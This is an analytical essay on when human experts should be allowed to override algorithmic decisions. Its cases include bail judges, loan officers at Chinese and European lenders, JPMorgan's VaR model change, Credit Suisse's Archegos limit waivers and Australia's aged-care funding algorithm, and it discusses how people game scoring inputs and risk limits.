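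These figures don't show whether the officers were right to lend where the AI would have refused. For those loans, Chen and colleagues estimated what the company would have earned by lending on the AI's suggested terms, although following the AI would have meant not lending at all. The estimate also assumes that a borrower repays as reliably at 18 percent interest as at 14.5 percent. The data include only approved loans, so they leave out good customers whom the AI would have accepted but an officer turned away. Chen and colleagues don't compare profits across the company's three periods. That would have tested the effect of bringing the officers back more directly, though the change in interest-rate rules would have complicated the comparison.

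### Decisions with no agreed right answer

In college admissions, no single outcome shows whether an officer was right to depart from a score. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* therefore tests something narrower, whether the score changes the decision. At a selective American university, the researchers built two models that were similarly accurate but placed more than 70 percent of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each of 19,545 applications, they randomly selected which model's score the admissions officers saw. A more favorable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission, even when the two models disagreed substantially.

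This is reassuring if the worry is that applicants win or lose places because of arbitrary choices in building a model. But the result would have been the same if officers had ignored the score entirely, along with any useful information it contained. The university also used the score only as a signal, never as a threshold, so the experiment can't show how officers would behave under a limit.

College advising poses a different problem. At Georgia State University, software flags students who are at risk, and advisers decide how to help. The university sees every student's later grades whether or not an adviser acts, but the adviser's help may change those grades. If she sends a student to a tutor and he passes, nobody knows whether he would have failed without the tutoring.

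Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, examined records of 5,269 meetings between students and five advisers. They compared students who looked alike in the data available to an algorithm, and checked whether an adviser's choice of action was still related to how the students later did. They found such a relationship for five of 20 types of action. They estimate that in two out of three actions, advisers plausibly used context the algorithm lacked to target the right students. The advisers' notes mention such context, including money problems and career plans.

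The test can't prove expertise, as Schechtman and colleagues themselves show mathematically. If an action helps everyone equally, students who receive it will do better even if the adviser picks them at random. In a randomized trial, the advising program raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. But the trial can't show how much of the gain came from the advisers' discretion, because it tested the software, the planning reviews and the specially trained advisers together.

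### What good overrides have in common

The bail study gives the clearest evidence of what separates people who improve on a model from those who don't. Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into a high-skill and a low-skill group. The threshold for "high-skill" was lenient, covering every judge whose estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90 percent. Even so, misconduct was 1.5 percentage points lower under these judges as a group than under the algorithm, and 3.5 points higher under the low-skill judges.

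High-skill and low-skill judges treated the facts in the algorithm, such as prior arrests, in much the same way. The researchers built a second model to predict each group's decisions from those facts alone, and the predicted decisions were about equally good for both groups. The high-skill judges' actual decisions were better than predicted, and the low-skill judges' were worse. The difference between the groups therefore seems to come from how they used other information.

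Low-skill judges were more reluctant than high-skill judges to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, though neither fact helps much in predicting risk. They were more willing to release people accused of violence against an adult, or about whom a court officer had noted a specific danger, though both facts predict misconduct. Among the 28 judges who answered a survey, the high-skill ones gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources, and less to race.

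Having information the algorithm lacks is therefore not enough to improve on it. Both groups of judges read the same reports, and the low-skill ones would have done better to ignore what the algorithm left out. They were also easily swayed by irrelevant events. After a hearing for an unrelated defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the high-skill judges' rate hardly changed.

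Some of the high-skill judges' advantage may come from the conditions they set rather than from better prediction. They ordered supervision before trial 12.8 percentage points more often and drug or alcohol conditions 9.3 points more often. If these measures prevented misconduct, the judges did better partly because they had more useful options than release or detention. A bank officer who asks for a guarantee before exceeding a limit does something similar.

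The Chinese lender's officers wrote comments that show which private facts went with better or worse lending. Liu (2026), discussing *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, notes that earlier researchers had to rely on indirect measures, such as the distance between lender and borrower. When a comment mentioned that the borrower's family would help with repayment, the officer's terms did better relative to the AI's by about 0.9 percent of the loan. An explanation of a past or current lawsuit went with a gain of 0.6 percent. When the officer and borrower came from the same hometown, the terms did worse by about 1 percent. A shared hometown could give an officer both useful knowledge of a borrower and a motive to favor him, and the motive seems to have mattered more. These are correlations, and officers may write more when they already have a strong case.

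To override well, a judge plausibly also needs feedback. Bail judges rarely see the results of their decisions, because when a released defendant is arrested again, the case generally goes to a different judge. That could explain why years of experience did not predict which judges did well. Angelova and colleagues suggest regularly telling judges which released defendants later got into trouble, but they did not test this. Such reports would still suffer from selective labels, because a judge would learn about people she should have detained but never about detainees she could safely have released. Feedback alone might therefore make her more severe.

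The third is a reason to care about the result. At the Chinese lender, officers did worse relative to the AI when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, and when they were deciding in the last working hour on Fridays. In July 2024, the company began to base half of each officer's evaluation on the default rate of loans approved in the previous 12 months. Afterwards, the effects of shared hometowns and Friday afternoons were no longer detectable, and detailed comments were associated with larger gains than before. But the pressure of lagging behind colleagues did as much harm as before, and officers did even worse than before when they were tired or the case was complex. There was no control group, so other changes during the year may have contributed.

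Other evidence on incentives fits this pattern. In Jansen, Nguyen and Shams's (2020) randomized experiment in car lending, machine underwriters outperformed human ones. Chen and colleagues report that this was partly because the humans underpriced loans to win business. The risk managers in Berg's study, who improved on loan officers' decisions, earned a fixed salary and took the blame for bad loans.

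### More discretion for people with a good record

A uniform limit restricts judges whose overrides improve on the algorithm as well as those whose overrides do worse. An organization could instead set each person's discretion according to how her past overrides turned out. The averages from the bail study give a rough idea of what this could achieve. They imply that the high-skill group handled about 22 percent of the cases.

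| Who may override | Misconduct compared with the algorithm alone, at the same release rates |
|---|---|
| Every judge | 2.4 points higher |
| No judge | The same |
| Only high-skill judges | About 0.3 points lower |

Forbidding overrides would bring nearly nine-tenths of the possible improvement, without anyone having to identify the better judges. Allowing only the better judges to override would add a little more. But if the court selected them so inaccurately that low-skill judges handled more than 30 percent of the cases in which it allowed discretion, their errors would outweigh the high-skill judges' gains. The case for discretion would be much stronger in a bank where most officers know their customers well and make sound exceptions.

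A judge's past performance helps predict future performance. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. When a judge's earlier record predicted one point more misconduct than the algorithm, the later half had 0.69 points more on average, with a margin of error from about 0.2 to 1.2. But they warn that the estimates are generally too imprecise to say reliably how good any individual judge is, even though most of the judges had decided hundreds of cases.

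#### Small samples

Suppose half of a bank's officers make good exceptions, of which 4 percent default, and the other half make poor ones, of which 10 percent default. The bank gives more discretion to anyone with at most three defaults in 50 exceptions. About 86 percent of the good officers pass, but so do 25 percent of the poor ones. If the bank instead allows at most 13 defaults in 200 exceptions, 97 percent of the good officers and 6 percent of the poor ones pass. An officer who makes 12 exceptions a year would need just over four years to reach 50, and almost 17 years to reach 200.

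The bank can reduce the role of luck by moving each officer's record toward the average of all officers, a method statisticians call shrinkage:

estimated rate = average rate + w × (officer's rate − average rate)

Here w is the share of the variation between officers' records that reflects real differences rather than chance. With 50 exceptions each, w is about 0.41. An officer with one default has a recorded rate of 2 percent, compared with an average of 7 percent, so her estimated rate is 7 − 0.41 × 5, or about 5 percent. That might justify a slightly higher limit but not unlimited authority. Rare, very large losses like those at the Chinese lender are even harder to anticipate because an officer may go years without one, so a cap on the size of any single exception would make sense even for officers with excellent records.

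#### Fairness

Two caterers with identical accounts could get different credit lines because one was assigned a more trusted officer. They may also be treated differently under ordinary discretion, but here the difference would be official bank policy. The objection is stronger in court, where a defendant's freedom would depend on whether his judge had earned the right to release him.

Officers can also object that comparing their defaults is unfair. An officer who handles struggling restaurants will have more defaults than a colleague who handles dentists, even if her judgment is better. Assigning cases at random would make their records comparable, but it would also break up the long relationships through which officers learn private information about customers. A bank could instead compare each officer's defaults with the number the model predicted for the same customers, as long as the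 model is equally accurate for restaurants and dentists.

Personal characteristics are also a poor basis for deciding which judges to restrict. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely than other judges to be in the high-skill group, but that estimate is imprecise, and a court that restricted all of them would penalize the skilled ones for their group's average.

Decision-makers with a good record on accuracy can still treat people unequally. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* reports Albright's finding that judges in Kentucky's bail reform were more likely to override the recommended terms with harsher ones for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants. An organization that grants discretion based on past record would have to check who benefits from overrides as well as how many turn out badly.

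#### Gaming

An officer who knows that her limit depends on her record can improve the record without improving her judgment. She can make exceptions only for customers who are obviously safe, and turn away the caterer with the hospital contract because one default would hurt her record too much. She can pass difficult cases to a colleague, or alter the inputs so that a risky loan never counts as an exception. Measuring profit as well as defaults would help with the first problem, because an officer who avoids every risk also earns the bank little. To address the other two, the bank has to control who gets which case and check the data.

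Frankel's minimum average score avoids much of this, because nobody's discretion depends on a past record.

If a bank bases officers' discretion on their record of past exceptions, it also has to give them a way to build that record. An officer under a hard limit can't show that her exceptions would be good, and one who loses her discretion after a bad run can't show that she has improved. The bank would have to let every officer make a few small exceptions a year, and accept some losses, to find out who should have more discretion.

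## Getting past a limit by changing the inputs or the model

An officer under a hard limit can't override the model, but she often enters the figures it uses. If debts of €23,000 lead to a refusal and debts of €10,000 would lead to an approval, she can type in €10,000. This input manipulation gets the loan approved without a memo, a wait or a manager's questions. More powerful people can also get past a limit by having the model or the limit itself changed.

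### Scoring a customer again until the loan passes

Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, studied 242,011 applications for consumer loans at a major European bank between May 2008 and June 2010. A loan officer entered facts about the customer, and the bank's system returned a rating from 1 (best) to 24. At first, the system rejected every application rated worse than 14. The officer couldn't override a rejection or add her own opinion of the customer, but she could change an entry and request a new rating as often as she liked, and each request was a scoring trial.

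Officers had good reason to try again. They could earn a bonus of up to 25 percent of their salary, based on how much they lent and on what terms, not on whether customers repaid. The average fee for completing a loan was about 20 times what an officer gained from a rating one notch better, so getting the customer across the cut-off mattered most. The bank also ranked its officers against one another at least once a week.

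On January 1, 2009, the bank tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11 because it was worried about the economy. It did not change the rating system, the bonus or the officers' sales targets, which created a natural experiment. If officers changed entries only to fix typing errors, moving the cut-off should not have affected how often they did so.

| First rating | Average trials with the cut-off at 14 | Average trials with the cut-off at 11 |
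|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1.81 | 1.93 |
| 12 | 1.93 | 2.76 |
| 14 | 2.09 | 2.58 |
| 15 | 3.23 | 2.73 |

The jump in trials had been between ratings 14 and 15, and it moved to between 11 and 12. Officers also made less effort for customers rated 15 or worse, who were now further from passing.

On May 4, 2009, one officer scored an application for a €4,000 loan five times in 13 minutes.

| Time | Monthly income | Liabilities | Rating | Result |
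|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4:03 p.m. | €1,900 | €23,000 | 12 | The system rejected it |
| 4:14 p.m. | €1,950 | €23,000 | 12 | The system rejected it |
| 4:15 p.m. | €1,950 | €10,000 | 11 | It passed, but the officer rejected it |
| 4:15 p.m. | €1,950 | €19,000 | 12 | The system rejected it |
| 4:16 p.m. | €1,950 | €10,000 | 11 | The officer accepted it |

The officer tried €19,000 and then went back to €10,000, so the final figure was clearly not a correction. Most cases are less obvious, so Berg and colleagues looked at how many borrowers defaulted within 12 months to distinguish manipulation from honest correction.

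| Loans that just met the cut-off | One or two trials | More than two trials |
|---|---|---|
| Rating 14, before January 2009 | 7.09% | 12.15% |
| Rating 11, from January 2009 | 7.83% | 10.11% |

The gap almost vanished two notches above the cut-off, where it was 0.5 percentage points before the change and slightly negative after it. This counts against the innocent explanation that customers with complicated finances need more corrections and are also riskier, which should be true at every rating. The revisions also did not make the ratings more accurate, since the first rating helped predict who would default but the later improvement did not, as one would expect if the new figures were false.

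Defaults were also more common when officers had rescored quickly, and when they had reduced the customer's costs or liabilities. An officer needs a document to support a higher income, but can lower a customer's total debt by leaving one debt out. None of these tests proves that a particular officer lied, but together the results are hard to explain as honest corrections.

Going from one trial to 2.6 was associated with a default rate 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points higher, compared with an average of 2.5 percent. The published version of the study, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), estimates that the officers' incentives cut the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. It also finds that manipulation was general among officers and that low performers manipulated more toward the end of the year.

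About 35,400 applications failed at the first trial. By the last trial, 15.8 percent of them, or roughly 5,600, had passed. Only 0.4 percent of the applications that passed at first ended up failing. Part of this imbalance could arise without dishonesty, because an officer has reason to look for mistakes in a rejected application and little reason to recheck an approved one. She then corrects errors that hurt the customer and misses those that help, so the ratings as a whole become too favorable even though each correction is accurate.

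### Why the override log stays clean

The bank's official systems kept only the last trial. For the €4,000 loan, they showed a customer with debts of €10,000, a rating of 11 and an approval within the limit. No override took place, so even a complete override log would have had no entry for this loan. Berg and colleagues could see the earlier trials only because one risk-management system had archived them. Loan officers generally didn't know about the archive, and the risk managers had rarely used it.

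False entries also damage the model. Suppose 1,000 loans have a recorded rating of 11. Of these, 800 belong there and default at a rate of 8 percent, while officers moved the other 200 up from worse ratings, and those default at 12 percent. The bank sees 88 defaults and will use the resulting rate of 8.8 percent when it next calibrates its ratings. The 800 correctly rated customers will look riskier than they are and may have to pay more interest. If the bank reacts by tightening the cut-off, more customers will fall just outside it and officers will have more reason to manipulate the inputs.

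An override does less harm to the data than changing the inputs. If the officer could have accepted the customer at a rating of 12 and written down why, the bank would still have the correct debts on file. An organization that forbids all overrides may therefore have less accurate information about its customers.

### A new risk model at JPMorgan

Banks limit their own traders with models too. Value-at-risk, or VaR, estimates a loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely, for example on 5 percent of days. A trading desk has a fixed VaR limit in dollars, and the model determines how much of the limit each position uses up. In the simplest version, where daily price changes follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ,

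largest permitted position = VaR limit / (1.645 × σ)

With a limit of $100 million and a σ of 1 percent, a desk may hold about $6.1 billion. If a new model puts σ at 0.5 percent, the desk may hold about $12.2 billion, although nobody has raised the limit and the market is as dangerous as before.

Something similar happened in 2012 at JPMorgan Chase. The bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested its surplus deposits, had built up an enormous portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to repay their debts. Other traders called the man behind the positions the London Whale, and a US Senate subcommittee examined the affair in its 2013 report *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*. In January 2012, the portfolio pushed the whole bank over its VaR limit of $125 million for four days in a row, and senior executives approved a temporary increase to $140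 million. At the end of the month, the unit adopted a new VaR model that lowered its measured risk from $132 million to $66 million, which ended the breach and gave the traders room to add to their positions.

The new model was at least partly a good-faith effort. Work on it had begun in 2011, the traders believed the old one exaggerated their risk, and an internal review group approved the replacement. But the model came from the unit whose risk-taking it was supposed to limit, and it contained errors. JPMorgan Chase had a task force of its own managers investigate the losses. According to CFO, a magazine for finance executives, the task force reported that the calculation ran on spreadsheets, that staff uploaded data by hand without enough quality control, and that they often changed the formulas.

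The task force found that the spreadsheet in one place divided a change in rates by the sum of the old and new rates instead of by their average. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the change is 9.5 percent of the average (10/105) but 4.8 percent of the sum (10/210), so the mistake halved the measured movement. The bank went back to the old model in May, and the portfolio eventually lost at least $6.2 billion.

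The new model removed the warning from the VaR limit, but that limit might not have prevented the loss anyway. Between January and April 2012, the unit breached its various risk limits more than 330 times, according to the Senate subcommittee. Managers and risk staff received reports of these breaches and mostly ignored them or ended them by raising the limit.

### Eight months of waivers at Credit Suisse

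Credit Suisse lost a similar amount without a faulty spreadsheet. Its client Archegos, the family investment firm of the trader Bill Hwang, used swaps to bet on shares. The bank paid Archegos when the shares rose, and Archegos owed the bank money when they fell. Archegos deposited collateral, called margin, with the bank. The bank would lose money if the shares fell so far that Archegos couldn't pay what it owed and the margin didn't cover the difference.

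The bank measured this danger in two ways. Potential exposure, with a limit of $20 million, was an estimate of the most the bank could lose if Archegos defaulted, leaving out the worst 5 percent of outcomes. Scenario exposure, with a limit of $250 million, was an estimate of the loss in a market crash. Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), based on a law firm's investigation for a committee of the bank's directors, describes what happened when Archegos exceeded both limits.

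| Date | Exposure | The bank's response |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Potential exposure over 10 times its limit | Risk staff asked the business whether it was comfortable with the margin, and it said yes |
| July 2020 | Scenario exposure of $828 million | Staff discussed stricter margin rules but never introduced them |
| August 2020 | Potential exposure of just under $530 million | The business persuaded risk staff to replace the "Severe Equity Crash" scenario with a milder "Bad Week" |
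| September 2020 | Scenario exposure still nearly twice its limit, despite the milder scenario | A new oversight committee discussed Archegos but set no deadline |
| January–February 2021 | Both limits still exceeded | Risk staff raised them to $50 million and $500 million |

Risk staff proposed the higher limit for potential exposure just after downgrading Archegos's credit rating. The bank's guidance recommended a limit of at most $10 million for a client with the new rating, so even the old limit was double that.

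In October 2020, Credit Suisse also gave Archegos a temporary ceiling of $900 million for scenario losses at one of its British subsidiaries. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the British bank supervisor, describes the approval in its *Final Notice* (2023), which fined two subsidiaries £87 million. British risk staff had noted drawbacks, but nobody passed these on to the senior managers who had to decide. The managers relied on the recommendation and approved the increase the day they received it. A month later, they extended it the morning after the request. The ceiling was only $100 million below the one for the safest clearing houses and governments. As in Aghion and Tirole's theory, the approvers had formal authority, but the people who wrote the proposal had real authority.

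Some of the staff's doubts about the limits may have been reasonable. The bank had changed its method for calculating potential exposure in January 2020, and both the business and the risk department distrusted the new numbers for all clients. But the scenario test, a separate measure, also showed that the exposure was far too high. The staff set aside the potential exposure numbers because they didn't believe them, and they made the scenario test less severe.

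In February 2021, the head of the unit that set Archegos's margin learned that the bank's existing rules for another part of the client's business would require $3 billion more. He had previously covered Archegos while working in sales. The investigators found no evidence that he passed the figure to the risk department. He asked an analyst for more forgiving rules, which produced a figure of about $1.3 billion. This was much like the loan officer's attempt to enter €10,000 instead of €23,000, except that he changed the formula rather than the inputs.

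Archegos ignored the resulting proposal. In March the committee decided to ask for $250 million if there was no progress, but that month the bank paid out $2.4 billion of Archegos's excess collateral. When Archegos defaulted on March 26, Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion. The directors' committee found no fraud or ill intent, and found that the risk systems had identified the danger.

### Hidden changes and open ones

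A loan officer cannot change the cut-off, so she can get past it only by secretly falsifying an entry. The trading unit at JPMorgan and the business managers at Credit Suisse could argue their case in meetings and emails, and colleagues with the proper authority approved the result. A powerful unit may therefore follow every procedure and still end up with a limit that no longer restrains it.

The two problems therefore call for different investigations. To catch the officer, a bank has to find something its ordinary records don't show. At Credit Suisse, the breaches appeared in regular reports for months, and more monitoring would have produced more reports of the same kind. The bank lacked someone who had the authority to refuse the business and was willing to use it. Risk staff worried that a sudden demand for more margin would ruin a valuable client relationship, and the business side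 rejected a proposal to demand $1 billion because it was "pretty much asking them to move their business."

Officers' changes cause small losses across thousands of loans, so the harm is visible mainly in averages. At Credit Suisse, by contrast, a single client cost the bank billions, and the waivers seemed justified until the last week because the client had paid every margin call.

### Signs of manipulation

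Repeated scoring is the most direct sign of input manipulation, if the organization keeps every attempt. The pattern is more suspicious when the attempts come minutes apart, reduce debts or costs, and stop as soon as the case passes. Counting attempts is less useful for judging individual officers, because each has few relevant cases. The average officer in the European study had 43 applications in two years. About six failed at first, and only one of those would be expected to pass later. Even an officer with a suspicious record may just have made more typing errors than usual by chance. A bank would learn more by pooling officers' records by branch, or by checking the documents behind a sample of loans that crossed the cut-off.

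An experienced officer may know in advance which figures will pass and need only one attempt. In that case, the sign is bunching, with too many cases just inside the threshold and too few just outside. An uneven count alone isn't enough to show this, since some ratings are naturally more common than others. Comparing it with the counts for the same ratings when the threshold was somewhere else helps.

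At the European bank, 39 percent of applications first rated 11 or 12 were rated 12 when both ratings passed, and 37 percent were after the cut-off moved between them. Berg and colleagues also ran a formal test and found no bunching in first ratings. Officers there seem to have entered the figures more or less honestly at first and altered them only after a rejection. If they had known about the archive, they might have worked out on paper beforehand which figures would pass. The number of trials would then have fallen and bunching should have appeared in first ratings, so an organization that announces it is counting attempts needs to watch for bunching as well as a drop in trials.

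A proposed model change deserves suspicion if it comes from the unit under the limit, is made during a breach, and lowers measured risk while the positions stay the same. These signs don't prove that the new model is wrong, since the people who use a model every day are often the first to notice its faults. But they have much more reason to report faults that restrict them than faults that help them.

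An organization can also record how each breach ended. Suppose a unit breaches its limit 20 times. The limit is working if 15 of those breaches end because the unit reduced its exposure, but not if 15 end because someone raised the limit, chose a milder scenario or replaced the model, even if someone approved each of those changes.

### Which controls have evidence behind them

The best evidence concerns pay. Agarwal and Ben-David (2013), in *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?*, studied a field experiment in which a large bank moved some small-business loan officers from fixed salaries to pay based on volume. Those officers made 31 percent more loans, the loans were 15 percent larger, and the likelihood of default rose by 28 percent. The experiment shows that paying for volume can cause worse lending, which the European study could not establish by itself because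 every officer in it had the same bonus scheme. It doesn't directly show that fixed salaries prevent false entries, because the bank's officers could use their own discretion.

Getting data from sources the officer can't edit also looks promising. When applications failed at first, officers' changes improved the part of the rating based on income, costs, assets and liabilities. The credit bureau's score and the customer's account history hardly changed, because officers had little influence over them. A bank that obtained debts directly from a credit register would remove the easiest way to improve a rating. It couldn't lock every entry, since honest mistakes need correcting, and even Australia's strict home-care tool now has an editing function.

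The European bank checked documents at random throughout the study, but this did not stop the manipulation. It ran the checks only after granting the loans, and although a salary slip can confirm an income, the file may contain no evidence of a debt that the officer left out. Having a second person read the documents before approval can work better, as it did with the mortgage bank's risk managers, but it costs much more per loan. Berg and colleagues conclude that banks have to choose between incentives that aren't skewed and robust procedures for detecting misreporting.

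The evidence on model changes and waivers comes from investigations of disasters. These show which controls failed, but not how often similar waivers did no harm. Creating an oversight committee is clearly not enough. Credit Suisse had set one up after losing $214 million on another fund that had far exceeded its limits, but the committee never set a deadline for Archegos to get back under its limits and did not discuss Archegos again for more than five months.

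A bank can prevent a unit from using a convenient new model to get around its VaR limit by adjusting the limit when the model changes. If the new model halves the measured risk of an unchanged portfolio, the bank can halve the dollar limit on the same day. The permitted positions then stay the same, and a unit that was over its limit is still over it. If the unit thinks it should be allowed more risk, it has to ask openly, and the bank can run both models side by side while it decides.

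## Limits that the person handling the case cannot exceed

Since November 2025, the people who assess older Australians for home care have entered each person's circumstances into the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), and an algorithm has turned the answers into a level of funding. The assessor has to accept that level even if she is sure it is wrong. She cannot ask for a different one, whereas a trading unit can openly ask for a higher VaR limit. Because assessors cannot override the algorithm, there are no overrides by which to judge the limit. Whether it works depends on how often the algorithm is wrong and on what other means exist to correct it.

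### How the Australian tool sets a funding level

The assessor interviews the older person and fills in the tool's form. If the person's condition requires it, the assessor also uses one or more of 11 clinically validated instruments, such as tests of mobility or memory. The algorithm then works in three layers, according to *Dot points on override* (2026), a set of emails, guidance and reports that the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released under freedom of information law. The first layer is what the person can do for themselves, the second is how well their existing help meets their needs, and the third is "compounding factors", which make their case more complex than that of someone with similar abilities and help.

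The Aged Care Rules, which have legal force, set out the first two layers. The Rules don't contain the regression equations (formulas fitted to data) that account for the compounding factors.

The result is no ongoing help, basic help such as delivered meals and transport, or, for people who need more, one of eight levels of the Support at Home program. When the program began, level 1 was worth about A$10,700 a year and level 8 about A$78,100. A separate algorithm sets the person's priority in the queue for funding.

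An official called an assessment delegate makes the formal decision. The Aged Care Act gives her that power but requires her to follow the criteria in the Rules. The department interprets the Rules as barring any ongoing level other than the algorithm's, so she has no real authority over the amount.

Suppose an assessor visits a woman who needs help with washing and dressing. Her husband provides it, so the form records her needs as largely met and the algorithm returns level 3, worth about A$22,000 a year. The assessor notices the husband is unsteady and forgetful, and doubts he can carry on another six months. She thinks the woman should have level 4, worth about A$29,700. Neither she nor the delegate can approve that, but she can check that every answer is accurate and tell the couple they have 28 days to ask the department for a review.

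She could also describe the husband's help as less adequate than it is today. That would be input manipulation with a kind motive, and it would be hard to detect because how well someone's needs are met is partly a matter of opinion. As the department points out, assessors still use clinical judgment when they complete the form, so a hard limit on the result shifts some of their discretion to how they answer the questions.

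### The override that assessors expected

Assessors had been assured they could apply clinical judgment to the algorithm's results, according to HelloCare (2026), a news site for the aged-care sector. Lynda Henderson, a consultant who served on the working group that helped design the tool, called the final system a fundamental betrayal of what the group had intended.

The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that a Senate inquiry heard the government decided to remove the override in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. That budget came out in May 2024, about 18 months before Support at Home began on November 1, 2025. The department planned to email assessors about the new assessment manual the day before the launch. In that email, it told them they could override the tool only to recommend residential care or certain short-term services, such as end-of-life care.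 They were not to use the override to move someone from level 3 to level 4, for example.

The department called this a clarification in its talking points. It also listed questions it expected from assessors, one of which began more bluntly, "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement". The prepared answers allowed no exception for First Nations people, though assessors could use culturally appropriate tests. Officials were to respond to questions about hardship by explaining the three layers of the algorithm.

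The software still had an override function because assessors needed it for the permitted cases, and it still prompted them for a reason. The department planned to monitor overrides and raise improper ones with the assessors' employers, as part of managing the employers' contracts. At least at first, the limit therefore depended more on the law and those contracts than on the software blocking overrides. An assessor who changed a level anyway would have left a written explanation of why she thought the algorithm was wrong. These explanations could help the department find faults in the algorithm, but assessors have little reason to write them if the department will report each one to their employer as a breach.

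### What the trial data could support

The Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing answers doubts about the algorithm by pointing out that it was built on more than 22,000 assessments. The department collected them in a three-month trial that began in April 2023. The consulting firm Taylor Fry then reviewed the data, and the department released the review along with other papers.

Taylor Fry mainly considered whether the data were good enough to build a classification that would run alongside funding assessments in 2024–25 without directly determining anyone's funding. It called a period of parallel running prudent before full use. It also noted that a human might still make the final funding decision, and described this possibility as an important consideration in its review and a limitation of its opinion. Its scope did not include whether the system would perform well enough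 to remove that person. The review therefore supports using the data to build an algorithm, but gives no support for making the result binding.

The data were also thin in places. Assessors seldom used the memory tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them. Fewer than 3 percent of participants, or at most about 660 people, completed each of the scales for depression and two kinds of incontinence. Taylor Fry thought this was probably because few participants met the criteria for using those scales. That is reasonable, but it still leaves little data on people with those problems, for whom an assessor's own knowledge may be especially valuable.

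Critics say the department never trialled the algorithm before the rollout. Aged Care Guide reports that this emerged at Senate estimates, where senators question officials about spending. The department cites the 2023 trial and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 that informed later changes. Both accounts could be true if the department tested the questions and collected the answers but never tested the final algorithm in its current role. A simple test would have been to have assessors record the level they would choose before seeing the algorithm's for a few months, so the department could learn how often they disagreed and in which direction.

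Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* adds that each of the 11 instruments has its own error rate and that the errors compound when the tool combines them. Errors in the same direction do add up, but independent random errors partly cancel out. If 11 scores each have an independent typical error of 1 point, their sum has a typical error of about 3.3 points, not 11. Even a small error can still move someone across the boundary between two levels. The article's more serious objection is that no studies have examined how well the integrated assessments predict the services people end up using or how they fare, so nobody can say how good the algorithm is.

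### The case for a hard limit

The government's strongest argument is that funding for home care is limited, so a higher level for one person leaves less for others. The assessor meets one woman and her tired husband but never the people still waiting, and she loses nothing by giving the couple more. The Australian broadcaster ABC's program *Four Corners* found that more than 4,800 people died in 2024–25 while waiting for care they had already qualified for, according to the petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*. The petition opposes the tool, but the figure also shows how much harm can come from spending too much on whoever reaches an assessor first. In the theory of optimal delegation, a principal should leave an agent no discretion if the agent's bias is large compared with what she knows, and sympathy for the person in front of her could be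 such a bias.

Officials most often justify these limits on grounds of equity. Two people with the same needs should get the same funding, even if one of them has a more generous assessor or a daughter who argues well. This is harder to achieve when many organizations employ the assessors. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* puts the value of these organizations' five-year contracts at A$1.5 billion.

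Discretion can also make funding less accurate. Suppose the right amount for people with the same answers typically differs from the algorithm's figure by A$3,000 a year. If assessors who judge freely are typically wrong by A$4,000, some too high and some too low, the algorithm is more accurate on average, even though it uses only what is on the form. Two assessors who visited the same person would typically differ by about A$5,700. If assessors were typically wrong by only A$2,000, they would be more accurate than the algorithm, though they would still treat some similar people differently.

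A limit without exceptions also protects the assessor. Families have no reason to press her for a higher level if she can't grant one, and she doesn't have to refuse them herself. Such a limit can also protect the policy. Credit Suisse had a justification for each waiver it gave Archegos, but together the waivers left the bank without a working limit. If the funding for some condition is too low, a government with a hard limit has to correct the rule for everyone with that condition, including people who would never have thought to ask for an exception.

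Sam Rae, the minister for aged care, also defends the tool as faster. At an August press conference with health minister Mark Butler, transcribed in *Minister Butler, doorstop* (Butler, 2026), Rae said that the median wait for an assessment was under a month, compared with up to ten months at the worst point of the old system. In October 2025, about 113,150 people were waiting, for an average of 53.5 days outside hospitals, according to ANAO. But the same reform merged three assessment arrangements into one, which could by itself explain shorter waits. Removing the override can't have saved much time. If assessors had spent 20 minutes on an override in 5 percent of cases, the average assessment would have taken one minute longer.

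The arguments about money and pressure support restricting overrides, but they don't require a ban. If an assessment organization could raise 20 of every 1,000 people by one level, at about A$7,700 each, the exceptions would cost A$154,000 a year. If the 1,000 people received A$30,000 on average, that would add about 0.5 percent to the cost, and the government could set the money aside in advance. Assessors would have to save their exceptions for the clearest cases, as in the model of Pokharel and colleagues. Some similar people would still get different amounts, but the quota would keep their number small.

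The equity argument holds only if the form records the differences that matter, because the algorithm treats two people alike if their answers are alike. Two women might get the same level because their answers about today are the same, even though one has a husband who can help for years and the other has a husband who is about to need care himself.

The best evidence for a ban comes from Angelova and colleagues' study of bail judges, most of whom did worse than the algorithm. But an assessor interviews the person at length and may examine the person's memory and mobility, so the assessor has more chance than those judges did to learn something the algorithm doesn't take into account. Without a comparison of the assessors' judgment with the algorithm's, there is no proof that the ban makes funding either more or less accurate.

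### What the review figures can show

Assessors can't correct a level that seems wrong, so an older person who disagrees with it has to ask the department to reconsider. The department received 989 such requests in the first five months after November 1, 2025, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25, according to David Batt's *Aged care assessments from humans not AI*, an opposition press release. By June 2026, the department had finalized 606 requests. Aged Care Guide gives outcomes for all but 65 of them.

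| Outcome | Requests | Why it may reveal little about the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmed | 92 | The level may follow correctly from the rules and still be too low for the person |
| Varied or set aside | 132 | The assessor may have entered a wrong answer, or new evidence may have arrived |
| Withdrawn | 215 | The person may have given up, or chosen a fresh assessment instead |
| No legal standing | 102 | The reviewer did not have to decide whether the level was right |

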